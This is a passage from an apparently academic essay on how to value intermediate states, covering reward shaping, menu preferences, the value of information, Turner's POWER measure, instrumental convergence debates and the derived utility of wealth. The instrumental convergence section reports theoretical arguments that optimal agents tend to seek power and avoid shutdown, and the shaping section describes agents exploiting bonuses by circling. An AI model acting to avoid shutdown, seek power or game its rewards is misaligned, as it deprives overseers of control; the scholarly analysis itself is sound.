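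A state's value also depends on what the agent will learn before choosing. The clerk's counter has an average value of 0.825 over normal days and strikes, but it is worth that much only if the traveller hears whether there is a strike before choosing. Averaging a state's value across environments therefore overrates states that are valuable because they leave a choice open, unless the agent will know which environment it is in when it chooses.

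For a very wide class of environments, it is not even clear which weights to use. Suppose someone has no reason to value s above s′, and so gives each environment the same weight as the one in which s and s′ swap roles. Then s and s′ have the same average value. The ticket can have a higher average only because the weights already favour environments in which trains run, and those weights are information about the environment, however they were chosen.

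### Restricting the class

The remaining reply is that nobody needs a scale for every conceivable environment. This seems to me the most promising reply, but it depends on how we choose which environments to include. "All environments in which the ticket beats the cash" is a class with a context-free scale, but nobody can tell whether they are in it without already knowing the ranking. A realistic restriction describes how the surroundings work without mentioning the ranking. The agent must be able to check that the restriction holds before relying on the scale, and the restriction must allow for the changes the agent will meet. For example, a scale that holds only on days without strikes is of little use to someone who will not hear about strikes in time.

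People restrict the class of environments more often than they notice. Boutilier and colleagues observe that analysts in operations research often build a model by hand and leave out the features they consider irrelevant. An analyst who leaves out a feature is assuming that it will not vary in a way that matters.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives an example of what a designer could know in advance. An agent moves around a grid, and its designer doesn't know where the walls are but does know that the agent can only move one square at a time. This rules out the great majority of conceivable environments, but it isn't enough for a context-free scale. If the goal lies between two squares, with a wall on one side of it or the other, each square leads to the goal in one environment and is cut off in the other, so their order reverses. A class of environments can therefore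 be realistic and narrow and still contain a reversal. Some restrictions do allow a context-free scale, and the one in Bellman's gold mines came close.

### Other players

An environment includes what the other players do, and the rules of a game often leave that open. Suppose two players each choose North or South without communicating. If both choose North, each gets 3. If both choose South, each gets 1, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. Both matching pairs are Nash equilibria, which means that neither player can gain by changing her own choice alone. Entering this game is worth 3 to a player who expects the North equilibrium and 1 to a player who expects the South one. (In a third equilibrium, both choose North with probability ¼, and the game is worth only 0.75.)

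If the player can get 2 by staying out, what she expects to happen in the game determines whether she should enter. The payoffs, the rules and her final utilities are the same whatever she expects, so a state description that includes all of them still doesn't determine whether "in the game" ranks above "out with 2".

If a player gave up 2 to enter, the other player may well conclude that the first must be expecting 3, and so choose North. The value of being in the game would then depend on an offer that has lapsed, because a player who gave up only 0.5 would have sent no such signal.

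Equilibrium play can also make the value of a state depend on its history. Suppose two players play the following game twice. If both choose A, each gets 4. If one chooses B and the other chooses A, the one who chose B gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both choose B, each gets 1, and if both choose C, each gets 3. All other combinations give both players 0. In a single round, both choosing B is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing C. Both choosing A is not, because each player would rather switch to B.

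Now suppose that both players plan to play A in the first round. In the second, they will play C if both played A, and B if either did not. A player who switches to B in the first round gains 5 − 4 = 1 immediately but loses 3 − 1 = 2 in the second, so neither switches. The second-round plan is an equilibrium after any first-round outcome. The second round is the same game with the same payoffs in every case, but reaching it is worth 3 to each player if both played A and 1 if either did not.

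This depends on a single round having more than one equilibrium. If it had only one, the players would play it in the last round whatever had happened before, and so, by backward induction, in every earlier round too. For games with several equilibria per round, Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* that, under weak conditions, almost any division of the average payoffs is possible if the game is repeated enough times, provided that the division is feasible and gives each player at least what she could secure for herself. They required play to be an equilibrium from every point onwards, as in the example above, so the result does not rely on empty threats.

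The state can include the history here too, but with nine possible results per round, there are about 3.5 billion histories after ten rounds. The players in the example need only one fact about the past, whether anyone has departed from A, but another equilibrium may depend on a different fact. We therefore have to know which equilibrium they are playing before we can decide what to record.

### Bonuses for intermediate states

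People also attach fixed numbers to intermediate states to guide an agent that is still learning. A reward that comes only at the end can take a long time to find. In reward shaping, the designer adds a bonus to the reward for certain steps and trains the agent on the sum, but still judges it by the original rewards. The bonuses can rank the states incorrectly as long as they leave the best policy unchanged. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which bonuses do that.

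Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper of the same name, shows how a bonus meant to encourage progress can reward going back and forth. A bicycle moves along a row of four places. Each step left or right between places costs 1, and the step from the last place to the goal pays 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 to each forward step between places, but none to the final step. A forward step now earns 2 and a backward step still costs 1, so each trip forward and back earns 1. Riding straight from the first place to the goal earns 3 × 2 + 100 = 106. Each extra trip forward and back adds 1 to that total, so there is no best time to stop.

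Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 rewarded a learning agent for cycling towards a goal but did not punish it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* includes the joke that nobody stands around opening car doors all day for fear of being stuck outside the car. An agent that received a bonus for every opened door would have a reason to keep opening them.

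The remedy is to take the bonus back when the agent leaves the state that earned it. If each step back on the row loses the 3 that the step forward gained, a trip forward and back costs 2, exactly as it did before there were any bonuses. In general, the designer picks any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and adds to the reward for a step from s to s′

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount. The γ is there because the agent repays later than it receives. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that an agent travels from home to a station, from which it can go on to the coast or back home. Give the station a potential of 10 and the other two places 0. Reaching the station brings a bonus of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Leaving it costs 10 one step later, which is worth 9 at the outset, whether the agent goes on or turns back. A bare refund of 9 would have left a profit of 0.9 on every round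 trip.

The same cancellation works on any path. Each state's potential enters once when the agent arrives and once, with the opposite sign and the same discounting, when it leaves. Over T steps only the two ends remain:

Σ γᵗF(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero as T grows. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy therefore loses the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. *Reward Shaping* (2025), a set of lecture notes, credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975 and adds that a nearly optimal policy stays within the same margin of the optimum.

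Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that in tasks that end, the leftover term must not depend on the agent's actions. Designers usually ensure this by giving every terminal state a potential of 0. Suppose the agent could end its journey at the station and the station kept its potential of 10. The agent would then keep the bonus of 9. If the reward at the coast were only 5, the agent would do better to stop at the station, although without the bonus it would have gone on.

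### What the potential is good for

The numbers Φ(s) are fixed, one for each state, and they are safe in every environment because they have no effect on any choice between policies. For the same reason, they may rank the states in any order, so they are not the context-free scale that the impossibility argument ruled out. With the bonuses in place, the value of each state is V(s) − Φ(s). At the station, the values of going on to the coast and going home both fall by 10, so the agent compares them as it did before.

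A potential helps only if it resembles V. If Φ equals V* for the environment, every state has a value of 0 after shaping, and an agent that looks one step ahead will choose correctly. Klassen describes a cruder potential for a grid where a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, and where each step gives a reward of −1. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square eight steps away gets −10. If a long wall stood between that square and the goal, the estimate would be poor and the agent might learn more slowly, but its best policy would stay the same.

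Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that starts with Φ as its initial value estimates and receives no bonuses makes the same updates throughout learning as one that starts from zero and receives the bonuses. Bahrpeyma notes that this holds for learners that keep a separate entry for each state and action, and that the two agents behave alike only if their choices depend on differences between values. Within those limits, a potential is an initial estimate that experience can correct, whereas nothing corrects a supposedly context-free scale.

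### Why no other bonus is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other transformation of the rewards can make a worse policy look best, except multiplying them all by a positive number.

A bonus that does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) can change which policy is best. Jenner and colleagues show that for any such bonus, there are two endless paths from the same starting state that collect different total bonuses. Suppose the totals are 6 and 4, and the agent can choose between the paths. If the original reward for every step is minus half its bonus, the paths are worth −3 and −2, so the second is better. Adding the bonuses makes them worth 3 and 2, so the first is better.

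Jenner and colleagues found that ruling out impossible steps does not by itself make more bonuses safe. The original proof allowed any state to lead to any other, but their result requires only that wherever two next states are possible, there could be an environment in which the agent chooses between them. The grid with unknown walls can meet this condition, in which case knowing that the agent can't jump across the grid gives the designer no additional safe bonuses.

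Fixed bonuses for intermediate states can work under stronger assumptions about the environment. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) studies bonuses for states that an agent can visit only once in each attempt. Its example is the game Pacman, in which the player must eat all the food in a maze before a ghost catches him. An eaten pellet does not come back, so the player can collect its bonus only once. In an experiment with a reward of 10 for winning and −10 for losing, the learner won 0.6 per cent of games after 1,000 rounds of training without bonuses, and 78 per cent with a bonus of 1 for each pellet. After 2,500 rounds the figures were 96 and 98.4 per cent. Adding a further reward of 1 for every step survived, which the player can keep collecting, reduced the 98.4 per cent to 12.9 per cent. Zhai and colleagues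 explain that the player concentrated on dodging the ghost. The win rate was still rising when training stopped, so some of the shortfall may be due to slow learning rather than a change in the best policy.

Even bonuses that an agent can collect only once are not harmless in the full sense of the theorem. For environments without chance, Zhai and colleagues proved that suitable bonuses still lead the agent along the shortest route if every route passes the same waypoints in the same order. If routes have different waypoints, the agent reaches the goal under suitable conditions, but may take a longer route.

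*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, by Devlin and Kudenko, reports that when several agents learn at once, potential-based bonuses leave the game's Nash equilibria unchanged but can improve the joint behaviour the agents finally learn. Both can be true because a game may have several equilibria, and a different first guess can lead the learners to a different one. In a long game with a good equilibrium and a bad one, the bonuses may therefore determine which one the players reach, and so how much entering the game was worth.

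## Comparisons that hold whatever the goal

Even if an agent's final utility stays the same, no single scale of value for intermediate states fits every environment. But in a fixed environment, some intermediate states are at least as good as others for every possible final utility.

Each policy an agent can follow from a state s leads to a lottery over final outcomes. Let L(s) be the set of these lotteries. If the agent chooses the best policy, the value of s is the expected utility of the best lottery in L(s). If L(s) contains every lottery in L(s′), then the best lottery in L(s′) is also available from s, so s is worth at least as much as s′, whatever the agent wants.

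The converse also holds if the agent can toss coins to decide between policies. With three final outcomes, each lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are the outcomes. Coin tosses fill in the points between any two lotteries in L(s), so L(s) is convex. If some lottery in L(s′) lies outside L(s), a straight line separates that lottery from L(s), and a final utility that increases from L(s)'s side of the line to the other makes s′ the better state. So s is at least as good as s′ for every goal only if L(s) contains L(s′).

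Suppose the traveller will spend the evening either at the coast or at home, and she cares only about which. On a normal day, the ticket lets her reach the coast with any probability from 0 to 0.9, since she can also stay at home or choose at random between staying and going. The cash gives her a range from 0 to 0.6, so the ticket is at least as good whichever place she prefers. Now add dinner in town, which she can buy with the cash but not with the ticket. If she wants dinner most, she will prefer the cash, so neither state is at least as good as the other for every goal. Even when one state's range includes the other's, and the ranking therefore holds for every goal, it still depends on the environment. In a rail strike, for example, the cash gives the wider range of chances of reaching the coast.

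Having more options can still leave someone worse off. Choosing takes time. If a menu of fifty dishes takes ten minutes longer to read than a menu of five, a diner who orders the same fish from the long menu gets it ten minutes later, so the long menu does not include every outcome of the short one. The rule also assumes that the agent will choose well later. If a traveller with spare money would spend it at the station bar and miss her train, she is better off with only the ticket.

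Other people may also react to what the agent can do. Suppose a safe holds £100, a robbery costs the robber £10 in effort and risk, and the clerk would rather open the safe than be hurt. If the clerk has a key, the robber expects to gain £90, so he robs the shop. If she has no key, he would lose £10, so he stays away. The key gives her an extra option but costs the shop £100. The key would do no harm if the robber's behaviour were fixed, but here it changes the environment as well as her options.

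### Menus and future tastes

A set of options is also an intermediate state when someone picks the set now and an item from it later. Economists call such a set a menu. If she already knows her later tastes, a menu A is worth as much as its best item:

V(A) = max u(x), over the items x in A

Someone who values a menu only by its best item never has a reason to prefer two menus combined to the better one alone, because that menu already contains the best item. Yet people pay extra for flexible fares and other arrangements that leave a choice open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, worked out which rankings of menus make sense for someone uncertain about her future tastes.

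Take a finite number of items and a person who can rank all the menus consistently. Kreps's theorem has two further conditions. One is that a menu must be at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. The other is that if adding the items B to menu A makes no difference, adding B must still make no difference after A has gained some other items C. A ranking meets both conditions exactly when one can write the value of a menu as

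V(A) = Σₖ max U(x, k), with each maximum taken over the items x in A

Here k runs over the possible future tastes, and U(x, k) is the utility of item x under taste k, multiplied by the weight of that taste. The condition about adding items rules out a person for whom a left glove adds value to a menu only if a right glove is also on it. The chooser will take only one item, so she has no use for a pair.

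Suppose the traveller must buy a ticket today for a trip tomorrow. There is a 0.6 chance that she will prefer the coast and a 0.4 chance that she will prefer the mountains. Going to the place she prefers is worth 1, and going to the other is worth 0. A ticket to the coast is therefore worth 0.6 and a ticket to the mountains 0.4. An open ticket, which lets her choose tomorrow, is worth 1, so she strictly prefers it to either of the others. If she already knew that she would want the coast, the open ticket would be worth no more than the ticket to the coast. A larger menu is at least as good whatever her tastes, but how much better it is depends on the tastes and their weights.

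A ranking of menus doesn't determine those weights, because a taste with probability 0.6 and a utility of 1 at stake contributes as much to the sum as one with probability 0.3 and a utility of 2. Different lists of future tastes can also fit the same ranking. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, let menus contain lotteries as well as single items, which makes the set of future tastes essentially unique. They also allow for a person who sometimes prefers the smaller menu, as the traveller with a weakness for the station bar would.

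### Knowing something as an intermediate state

Receiving a message changes a person's intermediate state. A signal is a source of messages, described by the probability of each message given each possible fact. The statistician David Blackwell found the exact condition under which one signal is at least as valuable as another in every decision. *Entropy and the value of information for investors* (Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano, 2013) starts from this result.

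A signal β is a garbling of a signal α if one could produce β's messages by randomly altering α's messages, without looking at the facts again. Blackwell's theorem is that α is at least as valuable as β for every utility function and every decision problem if and only if β is a garbling of α. The "if" direction again follows from inclusion. Someone who receives α can garble it herself, so every plan open to her with β is also open to her with α.

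The traveller at the ticket counter gains 0.125 from an accurate radio report about a strike that has a probability of 0.25. Suppose she instead hears the news from a neighbour who, one time in ten, reports the opposite of what the radio announced. If he tells her there is a strike, which he does with probability 0.3, she takes the cash, worth 0.6. If he tells her there is none, the chance of a strike is about 0.036, and the ticket is worth about 0.871. Her expected utility is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.871 = 0.79, so the neighbour's report is worth 0.09. The radio is at least as good as the neighbour for any other decision too.

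The exceptions are similar to those for options. Two farmers can agree in spring to share any losses from hail, but if a forecaster had already told them both whose field the hail would hit, the farmer whose field was safe would not agree. The extra information leaves them without insurance because each responds to what the other knows.

Most pairs of signals are not garblings of each other in either direction. Suppose that three firms, Ash, Birch and Cedar, are equally likely to win a contract. One report reveals only whether Ash will win, and another reveals only whether Cedar will. A common measure of how much each reveals is entropy, which for probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is

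H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and has the bit as its unit. Before any report, the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. The Ash report settles the matter with probability 1/3 and otherwise leaves two equally likely firms, an entropy of 1 bit. The average entropy left is 2/3 of a bit, so the report removes about 0.918 bits. The Cedar report removes the same amount.

Suppose someone earns 1 for correctly stating whether Ash will win, and nothing otherwise. With no report, she does best to answer no, which earns her 2/3 on average. With the Ash report she is always right, so the report is worth 1/3. The Cedar report is worth nothing to her, because she can do no better than answer no whatever it says. If it rules Cedar out, Ash has an even chance, and if it confirms Cedar, Ash has lost. If the question is instead whether Cedar will win, the Cedar report is worth 1/3 and the Ash report is worth nothing.

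A signal that removes less entropy can even be more useful. Cabrales and colleagues compare the Cedar report with a fallible report on Ash, which is always right if Ash or Cedar wins but wrongly names Ash one time in ten if Birch wins. The fallible report removes only about 0.79 bits, but it answers the question about Ash correctly with probability 29/30, compared with 2/3 for the Cedar report.

### Decisions for which entropy is the right measure

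Cabrales and colleagues show that entropy ranks all signals for a restricted class of investors. These investors can always keep their money, and before they receive a signal, no available asset has a positive expected return, so they have no reason to invest without new information. Their utility falls without limit as their wealth approaches zero, and they do not become more willing to risk a given share of their wealth as they get richer.

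Signal α dominates β if, at every price and level of wealth where no investor in the class would buy α, none would buy β either. This ordering is complete, and α dominates β exactly when α removes at least as much entropy as β on average.

The proof relies on an investor whose utility is the logarithm of his wealth. He is the least averse to risk in the class, and Cabrales and colleagues show that he is also willing to pay the most for information. Suppose he can bet on each of the three firms, and that every pound staked on the winner returns three. If the Ash report reveals that Ash will win, he stakes everything on Ash and triples his wealth. If it rules Ash out, he stakes half on Birch and half on Cedar, and multiplies his wealth by 1.5. The average gain in the logarithm of his wealth is

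1/3 × log₂ 3 + 2/3 × log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.918

which is exactly the number of bits that the report removes. If he has £100, he will pay up to about £47 for the report. The Cedar report is worth the same to him.

But the ordering is based on the highest price anyone in the class would pay, and individual investors may rank signals differently. Suppose the logarithmic investor can bet only on Ash, at the same odds. The Ash report then raises the average logarithm of his wealth by 0.528. With the Cedar report instead, he bets a quarter of his wealth when it rules Cedar out, and the average gain is only 0.057. So even within the restricted class, entropy doesn't measure a signal's value for every investor.

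The ordering also depends on what the investors believe at the start. If Ash has a 1 per cent chance and the other two firms have 49.5 per cent each, the Ash report removes 0.08 bits and the Cedar report almost exactly 1. If Cedar has the 1 per cent chance instead, the numbers swap. Cabrales and colleagues prove that no complete ordering of this kind holds for all initial beliefs.

In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) call a measure of the information in a piece of news valid if there is some decision for which it gives the value of that news. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions: news that leaves beliefs unchanged contains no information, no news contains a negative amount, and the expected total from two signals does not depend on the order in which they arrive.

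The condition about order excludes some natural measures, such as the distance between the old probability and the new one. Suppose the probability that the answer to a question is "yes" starts at 0.5. A hint moves it to 0.25 or 0.75, and a full answer moves it to 0 or 1. If the full answer comes first, the total distance is 0.5, because the hint changes nothing. If the hint comes first, it moves the probability by 0.25, and the answer moves it by another 0.375 on average, for a total of 0.625. If each distance is squared, the average total is 0.25 in either order. Frankel and Kamenica show that squared distance is a valid measure and that no valid measure has the mathematical properties of a distance.

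They also show that any measure of uncertainty that is zero at certainty and never rises on average when a signal arrives equals the expected loss from not knowing the facts in some decision. Entropy is one such measure. In the corresponding decision, a person states a probability for each possibility and receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. Someone who cares about something else has no particular reason to measure information in bits.

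For yes-or-no questions, every valid measure is also a weighted combination of simple decisions in which the agent acts if the probability of yes is above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, news that raises the probability from 0.49 to 0.9 is worth 0.4, while news that raises it from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth nothing because the agent would have acted anyway. Giving all thresholds equal weight yields half the squared distance. Giving increasing weight to thresholds as they approach 0 or 1 yields entropy. An amount of information that seems neutral is therefore an average over decisions, and choosing the measure means choosing how much each decision counts.

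### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, average over goals in a similar way, but for states in general. Kreps's formula adds up the best results for the tastes that one person may come to have. Turner and colleagues add up the best results for the goals that an agent might have, in an environment that stays fixed. They describe a goal by a reward function R, which they draw at random from a distribution D. With V*_R for the optimal value function under those rewards, they define

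POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

where E stands for the average over D. They subtract R(s) because the agent receives the reward of its present state whatever it does next. The discounts on all later rewards add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step.

Their example is an abstract graph, which one can picture as a few rooms. An agent in the cell can never leave it. An agent in the bedroom can stay there or step out onto the balcony, but from the balcony it has to come straight back in. An agent in the study can move to the library, and can stay in either room indefinitely. The reward of each room is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

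In the cell, every later reward is the same, and its average is 1/2. From the study, the agent can spend every later step in the better of two rooms. The larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so that is the study's POWER. In the bedroom, the agent stays put if the bedroom has the higher reward and otherwise goes back and forth. Either way, it alternately receives the larger of the two rewards, which averages 2/3, and the bedroom's own reward, which averages 1/2. This gives

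POWER(bedroom) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

or about 0.59 if γ is 0.9. So the study has the most POWER and the cell the least, although some of the goals in the average, such as being in the cell, make the cell the best place to be.

Averaging makes a state's value independent of any particular goal, but the value still depends on the environment. If someone locks the library, the study's POWER falls to 1/2. POWER also depends on D. If the only goal considered is to be in the cell, the cell has a POWER of 1 and the other rooms have 0.

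Turner and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and respond by counting the reward assignments that favor each state. Suppose a distribution of rewards gives the bedroom more POWER than the study. If we swap the bedroom's rewards with the study's and the balcony's with the library's, the study has more POWER, because everything the agent could do from the bedroom has a counterpart from the study. Across all the ways of reassigning the same rewards to the rooms, the study therefore has more POWER than the bedroom at least as often as the reverse. This is the inclusion argument applied after renaming the states. It replaces "for every goal" with "for most goals", where "most" gives each reassignment equal weight. Turner and colleagues point out that some goals may be more likely than others, and that people who design an artificial agent usually try to give it a good goal.

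They prove a similar result for agents that maximize their long-run average reward. In many environments, most ways of reassigning rewards make it best to avoid a state the agent can never leave, because the rest of the environment offers more places to end up. They conclude that such agents would tend to avoid being shut down.

A state can have higher POWER than another and still be the worse choice for most goals. Suppose three goals are equally likely, and state s is worth 1, 0 and 0 for them, while state s′ is worth 0, 0.3 and 0.3. The average is higher for s, but s′ is better for two of the three goals. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which, for a similar reason, seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. Averaging also requires a common unit, because doubling all of an agent's utilities changes none of its choices but doubles the influence of its goal on the average.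 Drawing every reward from the same range sets that unit by convention.

The result also depends on how outcomes are described, as Turner explains in an online post, *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives* (VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern, who based expected utility theory on axioms about preference). If a final outcome is a complete history of everything the agent does and observes, and any utility over such histories is allowed, the tendency to keep options open disappears. An agent locked in the cell has as many possible sequences of taps on the wall as a free agent has routes to walk, and each sequence counts as a separate outcome. The cell offers fewer options only if goals ignore most of the differences between these sequences.

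### Goals drawn at random

This mathematics bears on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim of instrumental convergence. Bostrom holds that some means, such as staying alive, keeping the same goals and acquiring resources, serve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the claim by drawing an agent's desires at random. Each complete way the world might turn out gets a utility drawn independently of the others, with the same average for all and with high and low values equally likely.

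If two acts have different prospects, each is then equally likely to be the better one. With three or more acts, Gallow finds a bias towards those that leave less to chance. Suppose that act A leads to one outcome for certain, that acts B and C each lead to one of two outcomes with equal probability, and that all five outcomes are different. If the utilities follow a normal distribution, A is the best act for about 37 per cent of goals, and B and C for about 32 per cent each. The expected utilities of B and C are each an average of two random numbers, so they tend to be closer to the middle than A's. This also makes A the most likely to be the worst.

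Gallow finds two other biases, one towards keeping one's present desires and one towards acts that leave more choices for later. If the value of each outcome is a random number, an agent that can later choose between two outcomes gets the higher of two numbers, and has a 2/3 chance of doing better than an agent with only one outcome. But he finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's fears about highly intelligent machines. Gallow can therefore agree with Turner and colleagues that options are useful for most goals, and still disagree with them about how much this shows about resources or control over other people. That depends on whether a particular resource opens up more outcomes in a given environment.

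Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, object to the bias towards keeping one's desires. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so isn't neglecting the means to one of its ends. This seems right about what the agent ought to do after the change. But before the change, the agent can still calculate V(s) with its present utilities, and by that measure a future in which it pursues something else will usually be worth less. The dispute is over whether rationality requires the agent to act on that calculation.

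Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to keep what is right in Bostrom's claim without Turner's assumption that goals consist of discounted rewards. He treats an option as the set of lotteries it makes available, like L(s) above, and allows any utility function over final outcomes except those that value all outcomes equally. The random utilities must not favour any outcome in advance. Tarsney concludes that power is to some extent a convergent goal, but that neither power nor any other such goal can rank all of an agent's options. Predicting a choice between two unranked options requires knowing something about the agent's actual ends. For example, if one act guarantees a single outcome and another gives an even chance of two different outcomes, each act is better under half of all goals.

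Tarsney argues that the ranking becomes more informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome it likes has every lottery available, so by inclusion no other state can be better for any goal. If it can do this with probability 0.99, and its utilities run from 0 to 1, its position is worth at least 0.99, and only an alternative that almost guarantees its favourite outcome could be better.

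Even so, an agent may have to give up too much to reach a valuable state. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. It points out that agents have several goals and are not always willing to sacrifice all the others to one of them. Suppose that the agent in the bedroom can reach the study only by locking someone else in the cell. The study has about 0.08 more POWER than the bedroom, but POWER is an average that doesn't count the harm to the other person. An agent that gives enough weight to that harm will stay in the bedroom, even if the study would help it achieve everything else it wants.

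## Environments in which one scale works

Comparisons that hold for every goal leave most pairs of states unranked. We can rank more pairs if we fix the agent's ends and limit how its environments may differ. Economists know exactly which limits are needed for money, and mathematicians know them for games that consist of separate parts. Chess players find a scale of piece values useful even without exact conditions for when it works.

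### The derived utility of wealth

People want money mostly for what they can do with it later, which includes investing it again. Take an investor who cares only about her wealth on some final day, and let u(w) be her utility for ending with wealth w. Backward induction then gives a value to wealth on every earlier day. With n periods to go,

Vₙ(w) = max E[Vₙ₋₁(w′)], with V₀(w) = u(w),

where w′ is her wealth one period later, E stands for the expected value, and the maximum is over the investments open to her. Pennacchi, in *Multiperiod Consumption and Portfolio Choice*, a set of lecture slides, calls this function the derived utility of wealth. *Investing for the Short and the Long Term* has the same recursion and also uses the name "indirect utility".

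Derived utility can look very different from u. Suppose the investor has £50 and needs £100 on the final day, so £100 or more has utility 1 and anything less has utility 0. If there are no bets left, her £50 is worth 0. If she can bet any amount she has at even money on one fair coin toss, she should stake all of it, and her £50 is worth 0.5. £49 would be worth 0, because doubling it gives only £98. With two tosses left, £25 is worth 0.25, and £75 is worth 0.75, because she can stake £25 and, if she loses, stake the remaining £50.

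If she can take fair bets of any size at any odds, derived utility becomes the straight line w/100 for all w up to 100. She achieves this by staking everything on a bet that takes her to £100 with probability w/100 and otherwise leaves her with nothing. She can't do better, because fair bets leave her average wealth at w. If she ends with at least £100 with probability p, and never ends in debt, her average wealth is at least 100p, so p can't exceed w/100.

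Some choices rank in opposite orders in these two environments. Suppose that, before any betting starts, she can exchange her £50 for either £60 or a coin toss that pays £100 or nothing. The toss is worth 0.5 in both environments, but the £60 is worth 0 if there will be no bets later and 0.6 if she can make fair bets later.

More money is at least as good as less in both environments, as long as she can leave the surplus alone. Ranking definite sums is therefore easy, and apart from ties any increasing function of wealth will do it. The difficulty lies in ranking gambles, even those that resolve before her next decision. For that, the expected value of the scale must give the right order, which is a stronger requirement than the one for a context-free scale, where the numbers only have to rank the states themselves. Any change to a utility function other than rescaling it or adding a constant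 reverses some choices between gambles, so the investor can use u as her scale on every day just when

Vₙ(w) = a · u(w) + b,

where a is positive and neither a nor b depends on w.

### When an investor can ignore the future

An investor is myopic if she treats each period as if it were the last. Mossin (1968), in *Optimal multiperiod portfolio policies*, worked out when this is optimal.

The simplest case is logarithmic utility, u(w) = ln w. Let X be the factor by which her investments multiply her wealth in one period. It depends on the market and on how she divides her money, but not on how much she has. With one period to go,

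V₁(w) = max E[ln(wX)] = ln w + max E[ln X].

The last term, denoted m₁, is the same for a rich investor and a poor one, so both should divide their money in the same proportions. One period earlier, an investor maximizes the expected value of ln(wX) + m₁. Her choice doesn't affect m₁, so she faces the same kind of problem again, and V₂(w) = ln w + m₂ + m₁, where m₂ is the corresponding term for the earlier period. Derived utility is therefore ln w plus a constant, however many periods remain.

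If her only investment is an even-money bet that she wins with probability 0.6, she should stake 20 per cent of her wealth, the difference between her chances of winning and losing. With £1,000 she stakes £200, whether she can make one such bet or fifty. For the person who has £50 and needs £100, the best stake depends on how many bets remain. If she can make this bet only once, she should stake all £50, which gives her a 0.6 chance of reaching £100. If she can make it three times, she should stake £25 first, which raises her chance to 0.648.

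The constant does matter when two options come with different opportunities. Each bet at these odds adds about 0.02 to the logarithmic investor's expected utility, so ten of them are worth as much to her as a 22 per cent increase in wealth. She should therefore prefer having £1,000 and access to the ten bets over having £1,200 and no access. Her scale is correct for comparing amounts of money, and gambles on them, within the same market but not across markets.

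The other case is power utility, u(w) = wᶜ/c, where c is less than 1 and not 0. Now the return multiplies the utility of wealth:

V₁(w) = max E[(wX)ᶜ/c] = k₁ · wᶜ/c,

where k₁ is a positive number that does not depend on w. If returns in different periods are independent, an earlier period multiplies the result by another such number. The shape of the function stays the same, and so does the best division of her money. An investor with c = ½ stakes 38 per cent of her wealth on each of the bets above, and one with c = −1 stakes 10 per cent.

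### When one return predicts the next

Today's events may also reveal something about tomorrow's returns. For the logarithmic investor, m₁ then depends on the news. But m₁ is only added to ln w, and her choice of investments does not affect the news if her trades do not move the market, so m₁ adds the same expected amount to every choice she could make today. In the power case, the news changes k₁, which multiplies her utility of wealth. If k₁ tends to be higher after a win, a pound is worth more to her after a win than after a loss, so she has a reason to arrange to have more money after a win.

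Ferguson and Gilstein (1985), in *A General Investment Model*, give an example with a coin of unknown bias. At the start every bias is equally likely, and an investor with c = ½ can bet at even money on each toss. If there is only one toss, she stakes nothing, because her chance of winning is a half. If there are two tosses and she wins the first, she will put her chance of winning the second at 2/3 and stake 60 per cent of her wealth, which multiplies her expected utility by about 1.054. If she loses the first, she will stake nothing on the second. A pound is therefore slightly more useful to her after a win, so she should stake 5.3 per cent of her wealth on the first toss.

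With fourteen tosses to go, she should stake 97.3 per cent of her wealth. If she loses, she will think the odds are two to one against her on the next toss, but she should still stake 11.7 per cent of what remains. Betting teaches her nothing extra about the coin, because she sees every toss whether or not she bets. Ferguson and Gilstein explain that her wealth can grow exponentially if the coin is strongly biased in her favour, and she wants to have plenty of it in that case. An investor with logarithmic utility stakes nothing on the first toss, however many remain.

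An investor with c = −1 makes the opposite adjustment. If she has seen one win and so puts her chance of winning at 2/3, she stakes 17.2 per cent of her wealth when one toss remains but 2.3 per cent when sixteen remain.

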